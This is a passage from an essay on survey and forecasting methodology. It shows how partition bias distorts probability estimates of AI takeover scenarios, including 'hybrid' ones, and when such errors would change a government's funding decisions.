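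The same formula suggests estimating the probability of a hybrid by subtracting one answer from another. The forecaster reports 10.4% when asked a direct yes-or-no question about whether a hybrid will happen. She reports 19.4% when asked about AI takeover with hybrids included, and 14% with them excluded. Subtracting cancels the pull towards one half, which is the same in both answers, and leaves 5.4 points, much closer to her real belief of 6%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* presents preliminary evidence for a method based on the same property, but for quantities rather than takeovers. The same people would have to answer both questions, because differences between groups can produce impossible results, as they did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

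Asking for a range instead of a single number is less promising. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper estimates still depended on the number of categories. Asking for frequencies may help somewhat, because Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking affected frequency estimates less than probability estimates. A survey could ask how many of 100 futures like ours would end in a hybrid, but people can't count such futures as they can count deaths.

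### When is the error too small to matter?

If hybrids have a probability of 0.5% instead of 6%, and the probabilities of the other two kinds of takeover stay the same, the true total is 16.5%. A plain sum gives 16% if it omits hybrids and 17% if it counts them twice. Few decisions would depend on an error of half a percentage point. It is also much smaller than the gap of almost 20 points that remained between the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project.

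A 6-point error may not change a decision. A government that would pay for better audits of AI at any risk above 5% should pay for them whether the total is 16%, 22% or 28%. If it would pay only above 20%, omitting hybrids would lower the total from 22% to 16% and lead it to wrongly refuse. The error matters more when a government must choose between safeguards. If the budget goes to the programme for the larger danger, moving the 6% for hybrids from one label to the other is enough to change which programme receives it.
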